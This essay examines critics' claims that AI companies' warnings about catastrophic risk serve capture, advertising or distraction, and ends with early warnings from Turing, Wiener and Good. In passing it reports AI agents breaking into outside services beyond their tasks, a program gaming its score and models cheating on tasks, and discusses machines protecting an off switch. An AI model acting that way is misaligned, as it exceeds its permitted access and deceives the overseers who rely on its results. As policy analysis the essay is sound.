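By March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic might be acting from ideology, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Whatever its motives, he considered the company's policy a form of regulatory capture, because making developers ask Washington's permission to release models would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

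That summer the heads of three frontier developers published proposals within five weeks of each other. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted an agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model from the first day. Hassabis preferred a body like FINRA, which American brokers fund and which polices them under federal supervision. The new body's reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory. Altman proposed a US-led forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies.

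Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that models would have to wait for their tests, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture". He considered the industry-funded version a disguised government agency.

His two complaints are in tension. If only frontier models need approval, the approval queue delays Anthropic and OpenAI while small developers go ahead. The queue protects the incumbents only if their challengers have to wait in it too. That could well happen, because a start-up becomes a serious threat to Anthropic at about the time its models reach the frontier. It would then be waiting for its first approval while Anthropic already had approved models on sale.

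Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power but attributed this to the cost of computing, and he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models. Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, arguing that large restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food-safety rules, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulated markets can stay competitive, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because training one leading model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

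After Amodei's September essay, Sacks wrote that the companies were asking for relief from antitrust law so that they could form a "cartel". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson quotes the post in a Townhall column. Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. When Amodei published his second essay, Sacks contrasted its "high-minded words" with the "mercenary deeds" of Anthropic's lobbyists.

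Sacks is right that a company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, because antitrust law doesn't prevent it. But Amodei wants the companies to slow down together. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause is the form of safety cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns, so the legal obstacle is more than a pretence.

A cartel differs from a barrier to entry because it limits competition among the companies already in the market. "Dario Amodei's AI Cartel," in *The American Conservative*, explains how AI companies could benefit financially from one. The frontier developers spend enormous sums on training because each fears that the others will overtake it. If they all agreed to slow down, they could all spend less. The article compares the outside evaluators to the published freight rates that nineteenth-century railway cartels wanted, which would have exposed any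 member that secretly undercut the others.

This part of the critics' case doesn't distinguish a cartel from a safety agreement. If two companies each spend $20 billion a year on training and both halve their spending, each saves $10 billion and neither falls behind the other. If only one does, it loses customers to the other. Each therefore wants an agreement, with inspectors to catch cheating, whether it is greedy or afraid of its own models. An outsider could learn more from the agreement's terms, because a cartel would want to discuss prices and customers, which a safety agreement doesn't need to cover.

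### From alarm to profit

The critics' combined argument is that alarm leads to a demand for rules, the rules impose fixed costs, the costs keep out new companies, and existing companies make higher profits as a result.

Critics offer little evidence for their claim that the companies' warnings create the demand for regulation. LeCun had at least one example in Murphy, who reacted directly to Anthropic's report. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei answered that the main cause was a lack of trust, and that the industry had not yet delivered the benefits it promised. If Amodei is right, politicians would face pressure to regulate even if the companies had not warned of catastrophe.

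Public demand for regulation also has to produce rules that suit the companies. A frightened public might instead get the ban that Sanders and Casar propose. The companies would therefore have to shape the drafting, and Andreessen supports this step with his story about the banks. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, which is the opposite of what Andreessen fears. Most also thought that the industry had not captured American AI policy. The sample was small and came partly from referrals, so the study is evidence of what informed people feared but not of how often it happens.

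The critics' best argument is about fixed costs. In a column that he says Anthropic's own model Claude mostly wrote, Erickson argues that an audit is a fixed cost, whereas legal liability grows with what a company's products do. He notes that Amodei's September essay asks for audits and doesn't mention product liability. But liability isn't always easier on small companies, because a judgment that a giant could pay out of a week's revenue can bankrupt a start-up.

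Whether the costs keep anyone out depends on who has to pay them. Erickson writes that under an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". This treats the threshold as something a company must reach before it may sell anything. In Amodei's proposal, the rules apply only above the threshold, so a start-up below it does not have to meet them.

Erickson's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airlines in 40 years. The Board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge, and Congress took those powers away in 1978. The FAA continued to check that aircraft were safe, and new airlines entered the market under its supervision. Amodei's proposal resembles the FAA more than the Board. A critic could answer that frontier developers are more like aircraft makers than airlines, and that certifying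 a large aircraft is so expensive that only a few companies in the world attempt it.

Whether companies would profit is the least certain part of this case. Suppose a rule costs a company $100 million in paperwork and delays a new model by two months, losing it $2 billion in sales. The company comes out ahead only if weaker competition brings it more than $2.1 billion. Critics seldom attempt this calculation, although they could use the argument about saving on training costs in it.

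If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 41% chance of holding. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk weakens in the same way. But a company has a motive as long as it expects to profit, and companies often lobby for things that turn out badly for them. A break in the chain therefore counts more against the effect claim than against the promotion claim.

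### When the government is supposed to gain

Some critics think the government or a political party would benefit most. Andreessen has said that officials in the Biden administration told him not to fund AI start-ups, because AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), an opinion piece, treats Amodei's September essay as the same plan proposed from the industry's side. In this version, the companies accept government control in return for protection from competitors, which fits Stigler's theory of regulation. The evidence for it is the recollection of one participant, Andreessen, who said that he was partly paraphrasing.

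Sacks gave a partisan version after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. He predicted that they would create a federal AI department, use its approval process to suppress what they considered misinformation, and end up with "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Misinformation is not among the dangers Amodei wants models tested for. Still, an agency that can block a model for one reason may look for others. Congress could limit that by listing the permitted reasons in the law. Going without a law doesn't prevent government interference either, since the Trump administration twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the summer of 2026.

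Another opinion piece, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), says the winner would be effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. It argues that people close to Anthropic would fill the institutions that judge other developers' models. This objection is about who should be allowed to evaluate models, and Congress could address it by barring evaluators with financial or family ties to a developer.

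Trump has called the danger a "hoax" that helps China. China would gain if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, but that would be true whether or not the danger was real, so it isn't evidence of a hoax. Sacks makes the more careful argument that China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn points out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content, although those laws don't limit the pace of development.

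### Cheap models from China

Amodei also faces nearly the opposite accusation, that he wants to use the American government against Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware, citing an earlier Axios story, reports that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, usually bitter rivals, were both warning officials about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds the timing of the call for a slowdown "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones at the time. She thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety". Von Thun warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

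A ban on using Chinese models in American data centres would protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, much as a tariff would, even if complying with every other rule cost nothing. *The American Conservative* adds that the chip export controls Amodei supports weaken the same competitors.

The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence of a protective motive than it seems. Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in July 2023, when no Chinese open-weight model threatened his business. In 2026 he added a call to slow down, and by then American models had become more dangerous and Chinese ones more competitive. Either concern about safety or a wish for protection from competitors would explain a warning at that moment. The evidence would be stronger if the companies asked for restrictions on Chinese models but not on American open-weight models that were at least as capable.

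### Which claims the critics make

The critics are often quoted together as if they agreed. The table sorts them by the four claims.

| Critic | Sincerity | Promotion | Effect | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Yes, about executives; mostly no about campaigners | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for misuse |
| Ng | Yes, about some companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, about extinction |
| LeCun | No, about some leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
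| Vance | Leaves it open | Suggests it | Suggests it | Implies exaggeration |
| Sacks | Leaves it open | Yes | Yes | Exaggeration only |
| Trump | Perhaps | Names China as the winner | Not his point | Yes |
| Von Thun | No | In part | Fears it | No |
| Loke | No | In part | Leaves it open | No |

Sacks shares a version of the fear, so readers who think the danger is imaginary can't cite him in support. In May 2025 he said that loss of control over a superintelligence and widespread job losses were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. He has since said that his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and had Anthropic in mind. He thinks that competition and open models are a better protection than a regulator.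 As he put it in August 2026, Amodei believes that frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

### The accusers' own interests

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the accusers seem to benefit from them. Their examples include statements by Andreessen and LeCun.

Andreessen ends his essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. The firm, a16z, says it built its own political programme so that established companies could not shut out new competitors. Gurley and Sacks are venture capitalists too, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. Fair Observer's *The End of the Negotiation* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that Sacks directed government policy on AI while personally invested in the industry.

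When LeCun first accused the three executives, he worked for Meta, which had built its AI strategy on models that anyone could download. Rules against open models would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still argued in July 2026 that making superintelligence widely available was a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. It also notes that Altman supports investment in open AI while selling closed models, so the companies' positions don't always follow neatly from what they sell.

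Nvidia's interest is simpler, because it sells chips to nearly everyone. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that Huang urged Washington that month not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, while officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models. A general slowdown would reduce demand for his chips even if it treated large and small developers alike, so his opposition provides little evidence about whether the rules would protect incumbents.

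The investors' opposition is more informative. People who have put their own money into small AI companies have good reason to work out what would harm those companies, and they think these rules would. But start-up investors hope that a few of their companies will become very large, so they would lose money even on a rule that exempted every small company and applied only to the ones that succeeded.

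## The case that warnings advertise AI and divert attention

Sacks and Andreessen fear too much regulation, but another group of critics, many of them researchers who study how AI already hurts people, mostly want more. They think talk of catastrophe helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful, drawing attention away from present harms, and letting the companies offer their own safety work as a reason not to pass binding laws.

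### Critics who want more regulation

Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google until 2020, when her job ended in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was one of her co-authors. They warned that such models absorb prejudice from their training text, and that readers mistake fluent output for understanding. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published the call for a six-month pause in 2023, Gebru, Bender and the paper's other listed authors objected that it dwelt on imaginary future minds. They wanted attention on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting low-paid workers and taking data without permission. They asked for laws that would make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

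The harms these critics have in mind are often small in scale and easy to document. A law about superintelligence would not have helped Robert Williams, for example. Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in 2020 for a theft he had nothing to do with, because a face-recognition program had matched him to a blurry image from a shop's camera.

In a 2024 article, "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that people who promise human-level AI and people who dread it share a set of utopian ideas, which they trace back to twentieth-century eugenics. That origin doesn't show that the ideas are false, but Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument about testing. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays because she knows what it is for, they argue, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a system that is meant to do anything. They want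 companies to build narrow tools instead. Many people who fear catastrophe would agree with this argument.

In May 2023 Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than machines taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told *Fast Company* that she was stunned to hear anyone deny that present harms, which fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers, were existential. The disagreement is partly about the word "existential", which Whittaker used for threats to a person's life or livelihood and Hinton used for threats to humanity. The rest is about whose suffering should come first, which is also why Shoker objects that existential risk gets more attention than military AI.

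Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gebru that the warnings distract from real problems, but they share Sacks's distrust of licences for AI developers. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but to spread over decades, because businesses and institutions change slowly. In 2023 they complained that the pause letter replaced each real problem with a speculative one. One example was the letter's question about whether machines would take every job, when AI was already shifting power from workers to companies. They think licences would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and would rather strengthen society's defences against many kinds of failure.

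### When a danger sells the product

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of the end of humanity is hype. A customer who hears that a model may soon outwit humans will probably assume that it can do routine work such as handling complaints. On this view, the people who sell AI and the people who fear it exaggerate its abilities in the same way.

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, and the model got far more publicity than research models usually did. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company, and in November OpenAI released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics see this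 as a successful publicity stunt. OpenAI could answer that it released the model in stages to look for misuse, and that finding little is a good outcome. OpenAI had no product on sale, so it lost very little by holding the model back, whatever its motive.

Warnings work as advertising only if the audience believes AI will be powerful but gives little weight to the danger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that investors see a 2% chance that a company will build a machine worth $50 trillion. That chance is worth $1 trillion. A frightening announcement raises it to 3%, which is worth $1.5 trillion. But if the announcement also convinces investors that there is a 50% chance governments will ban the machine, the value falls to $750 billion, which is less than it was before the announcement.

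Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks the advertising works. He posted on X on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. The Hong Kong newspaper am730's *沽注一擲原型｜Michael Burry質疑AI公司籲控制發展速度 目的為炒作IPO* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which he calls it "self-serving" for AI executives to talk of slowing down. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Valuation At $965B Could Swallow Domino’s, Clorox* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is "hype & puffery" for companies that want to sell shares to the public. He added that language models are not AI, that a pause would help incumbents whose rivals were catching up, and that talk of slowing down covered for growth that was slowing anyway.

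Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing* reports that Burry is betting against AI companies with put options, contracts that gain value when share prices fall, so he has a financial interest too. When a reader asked whether better models had changed his mind, he answered that "the tech is improving" and that this had nothing to do with his bet. He mainly objects to the price of the companies, and someone can agree with him about that and still think the models are dangerous. Anthropic's share sale also can't explain why its warnings began, because the company has talked about catastrophic risk for years, as Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* notes, though the sale might explain why the warnings grew louder.

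### Telling advertising from disclosure

In American law, puffery is boasting too vague for a buyer to rely on, such as "the best coffee in town". By that standard, a statement that a model could become dangerous may well be puffery, but a statement that a company's agents broke into a named website in July is not, because people can check it.

Whether a warning works as advertising also depends on the kind of danger. The ability to find flaws in software makes a model dangerous, but security departments would pay for it, so a warning about hacking also advertises the model. Customers don't want a model that cheats on its tasks or attacks targets unrelated to them. When OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had got into several outside services, it told customers that the agents were capable, but also that it had failed to control them. Some investors might be impressed by both, but a company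 that has to trust an agent with its payroll is more likely to be put off.

An investigator could also compare what a company tells different audiences. If it tells customers that a model is dependable and tells senators that the same model is close to uncontrollable, at least one of those claims is marketing. The timing of a warning is less useful evidence, because frontier developers raise money and release test results so often that almost any warning comes close to a funding round.

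Internal documents would be better evidence than any of this. Lawsuits against the American tobacco companies in the 1990s revealed memos showing that the companies had privately known about dangers they denied in public. A memo in which a marketing department planned a scare would strongly support the charge that the warnings are advertising. Private messages in which engineers express the same fears the company states in its press releases would count heavily against it, though a sincere warning can also help sales.

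### The distraction argument, premise by premise

*Nature* called in a June 2023 editorial for people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Its conclusion, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, was that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics have mostly made this argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out formally so that they could examine each premise:

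- Premise 1: talk of existential risk has four effects. (a) It increases hype and investment in AI. (b) Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation. (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks. (d) Political leaders aim their bills at possible future AI.
- Premise 2: if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
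- Conclusion: talk of existential risk distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the paper casts doubt on both. For each effect in the first premise, it examines whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and his co-authors find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. They think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the fear. They add that extra money could also pay for work on present harms.

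The paper accepts that executives are prominent in policy debates, though academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, by playing down the risks. The paper concludes that executives owe their influence to money and position, whatever they say about risk. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Gebru. She could agree that the executives were already powerful and still object that existential risk gives them a subject on which they count as experts and a man wrongly arrested in Detroit does not.

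The paper finds little sign of the third effect, that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in February 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline, because a present harm was damaging the brand. The paper also cites whistleblowers who complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted as much alarm as possible would be unlikely to use such agreements, although one that wanted to control the alarm might.

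Their main evidence about politicians comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. He objected in part that the bill overlooked smaller, specialized models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

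The paper disputes the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. It reports that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for organizations that work on it held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. It concedes some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data helps make AI fairer but may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

Steady attention to present harms is weaker evidence against the critics than it looks, because their claim is about what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose a legislature held 12 hearings on AI one year, 10 of them about present harms, and 40 the next year, 15 of them about present harms. The number of hearings about present harms rose by half, but their share fell from 83% to 38%. A critic would say that without the warnings most of the 40 hearings would have been about present harms, while a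 defender would say that there would still have been only 12 hearings. Search totals can't show which of them is right.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. On the other side, the paper quotes Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, among others making the distraction argument. He said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. Meta's stake in open models suggests that a company can use the distraction argument for its own purposes too.

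### Experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the argument, that reading about existential risk makes people less worried about immediate harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

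They randomly divided participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

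Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The existential headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

The results for immediate harms were less consistent. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised concern about AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of distraction. In the second, they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would produce three or four "significant" results by chance, on average, even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051,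 against a threshold of 0.05). In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11, which was not statistically significant. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which allows for a small fall, but not one as large as in the second experiment.

They found no consistent evidence of distraction, so their title claims a little more than their results support. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

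The experiments also provide little evidence about the people whom the critics worry about most. Participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, because a high rating for one didn't require a lower rating for another. A senator who schedules a hearing on superintelligence has less time for hearings on other dangers, and an editor has limited space on the front page. The participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while officials hear the same warnings for years, often from lobbyists.

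Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better test of officials' attention, with mixed results. The government built the agenda around the dangers of frontier models, and more than a hundred organizations and individuals signed a letter calling the event a missed opportunity that had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. But Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, gave a speech about present harms. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that cuts off an old man's health care is not an existential threat to him. The summit narrowed the official agenda, but it also gave her an audience she might not otherwise have had. Researchers could test this more systematically by checking whether coverage or hearings about bias fall below their usual level in the weeks after a big story about extinction.

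Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from organizations that want more public engagement with AI policy, report that these warnings have not produced lasting mobilization. They say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This makes it less likely that fear of extinction is distracting people from present harms. A suspicious reader could also conclude that a company hoping for a passive public would benefit from talking about extinction, since such warnings haven't led to lasting action.

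### Safety work in place of law

The critics' third charge is that companies use their own safety work to prevent binding laws. Yew and Judge (2025) make this argument in the most detail in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. Both have ties to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded, so this criticism comes from within the research community that takes the danger of AI seriously.

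Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the law professor Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing programs such as Napster. A company can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it, for example by designing software so that the law seems not to apply. It can also try to change the law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technology can also help a company change the law.

Their cases of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match online advertising with purchases in shops. They used a form of encryption that reveals which records two databases share without exposing the rest. Google said that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information, and many privacy laws apply only to such information. But Google still learned which advertisements led to sales. Techniques that protected users' privacy were also becoming an argument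 for exempting the company from inspection. In 2021 Google told the European Union that some of them, which leave data on users' own devices, would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets.

These examples show how the mechanism works, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk. The cases of change are closer to it, and the most important one involves evaluations, the tests that developers run to check whether a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability level. They present the tests behind these promises as rigorous. But in 2023 OpenAI told the American government that the science of such tests was "nascent", and asked it to help the science mature. Amodei used the same word in 2024 when discussing SB 1047, and said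 the state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge describe a loop. They argue that tests are treated as good enough to justify trusting the companies' voluntary promises, yet too immature for a legislature to rely on. The remedy is more research, which the companies help to pay for and which makes the voluntary system look more scientific. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel. They also point out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, often publishes neither its results nor what the companies did about them. The public learns that a test took place and may find that reassuring.

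The two statements about tests don't strictly contradict each other. A doctor may use a promising new test that no sensible legislature would require by law, because she can stop using it next month, while a statute might last twenty years. But the excuse becomes less convincing over time. A sincere company should be able to say what would make the science mature enough, and roughly when.

Two smaller cases concern open-weight models and alignment. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final text exempts it, except for prohibited uses, high-risk uses and some uses that require transparency. Many others also wanted the exemption, so it is hard to know how much Google's request mattered. Yew and Judge also worry about alignment methods in which one AI system supervises another. These methods save labour but can make it harder to tell which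 person was responsible for an accident.

They are careful not to claim too much. They don't argue that the techniques fail to protect people. They describe what a safety practice can do for a company, but don't claim this proves why the company adopted it. They also don't try to measure how much weaker any law became as a result. Their description fits Amodei's 2024 position better than his November 2026 call for binding legislation.

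### Who pays the inspector?

Karpf made a related objection to the voluntary evaluators in Amodei's September essay. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf replied that banks have these supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he argued that an evaluator with the same skills on a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he expects the money to come from people who have invested heavily in the company.

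He cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001, as an example of monitoring without government enforcement. But American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The problem was that Enron chose and paid Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million from the audit and another $27 million from other work for Enron. The example therefore supports his question about pay better than his point about enforcement. Amodei's later proposal would make evaluators compulsory, but evaluators can still depend on the companies they inspect even when the law requires them.

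Karpf would also use the government's existing powers. He cites the view of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. This suits critics who care most about present harms, because the agency wouldn't have to wait for Congress to settle whether superintelligence is possible.

### Opposite predictions about lobbying

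Critics who say that safety practice replaces law and critics who allege regulatory capture both accuse the companies of using safety for profit, and people often repeat the two arguments together. But the arguments imply opposite behaviour. If Sacks is right, a frontier developer should want binding rules, the more expensive the better, as long as its competitors must follow them too. If Yew and Judge are right, the developer should praise safety, publish a framework, fund research and resist any rule that a regulator could enforce against it.

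The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, describes SB 1047 as baseline documentation and review for the largest companies' most advanced models. It says that large parts of the industry fought even this, after persuading the federal government to follow the industry's lead on testing. Yew and Judge would expect this opposition, which counts against the view that the whole industry wants to be regulated. Companies can disagree about regulation, and a company can change its position once rivals start to catch up.

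The advertising charge predicts little about lobbying, since a company can frighten investors and then support a bill, oppose it or ignore it. Support for a weak federal law that preempts state laws also does little to distinguish the other two charges, because Sacks could call the law protection for incumbents, while Yew and Judge could call it a way to escape regulation. The companies' response to a strict bill with real penalties and an exemption for small developers would be more informative, because a company seeking protection from start-ups would gain little from it and a company avoiding oversight would have strong reason to oppose it.

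## Whether the concern is older than the companies and the laws

Decades before any company sold advanced AI or any legislature considered a law about it, people warned that machines might escape human control. Until 2014 few of them asked for regulation, and one of the best known argued that regulation would fail. Some had other things to gain from the warnings, such as research money or book sales.

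### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory behind the general-purpose computer, spoke about thinking machines on BBC radio in 1951. In one talk he said they would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another he imagined keeping them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought people would still feel greatly humbled. He expected this within the next thousand years, if it happened at all, so his warning was not urgent. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads his remarks as gentle mockery of frightened people, though partly serious.

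Turing had some connection to industry, because he had written the programming manual for a computer that the engineering firm Ferranti was starting to sell. But talk of machines taking control would not have helped Ferranti's sales, and Parliament was not considering a bill on the subject.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at MIT, made a fuller argument in the *Science* paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the common assumption that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and so must stay under their control. His example was a checkers program that could beat the man who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

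Wiener worried about speed as well as skill. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know they should switch it off until it is too late. A bottle factory set to maximize output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". OpenAI's boat program showed the same problem 56 years later, when it scored points without finishing the race.

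Wiener may have earned some royalties from alarm about automation, because he wrote popular books on the subject. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his autobiography, where he describes his decision to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines. But he also made sacrifices for his views. In 1947 he published a letter refusing to share his wartime work with a missile researcher at an aircraft company, and said he would not publish any future work that might do harm in the hands of militarists.

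In 1960, four months after Wiener's article, *Science* printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program. Samuel argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them. Much of the later debate is about intentions that follow from the programmer's, since a harmless instruction may give a machine a reason to protect its off switch. Wiener, who gave the warning, was a professor, while Samuel worked for IBM, then the largest computer company in the world.

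I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, took the idea further in a lecture in December 1958, published the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The paper lists his employer as the Royal Naval Scientific Service. He said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes, Good said this might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. A department of IBM sponsored the lecture, according to a note on the paper's first page. This is the earliest link between the concern and a company's money, but a sponsor of research lectures doesn't necessarily choose what the lecturer says.

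Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument in the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

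In the paper's first sentence, which people quote less often, Good declared that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Another scholar had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He meant that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant. He also discussed how a builder might raise the money for one.

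Someone who thinks warnings advertise AI could use this paper as an early example, since Good called the machine immensely valuable, possibly disastrous and worth a very large investment. But he wanted people to build it sooner, so a law restraining its builders would have defeated his purpose. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reports that Good later changed his mind, according to what his former assistant told Barrat. In notes from 1998, after he had retired, Good wrote that he suspected "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought competition between countries would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

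### Science fiction and philosophy

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that machines more intelligent than people would appear between 2005 and 2030 and soon end the human era, with extinction as one possible result.

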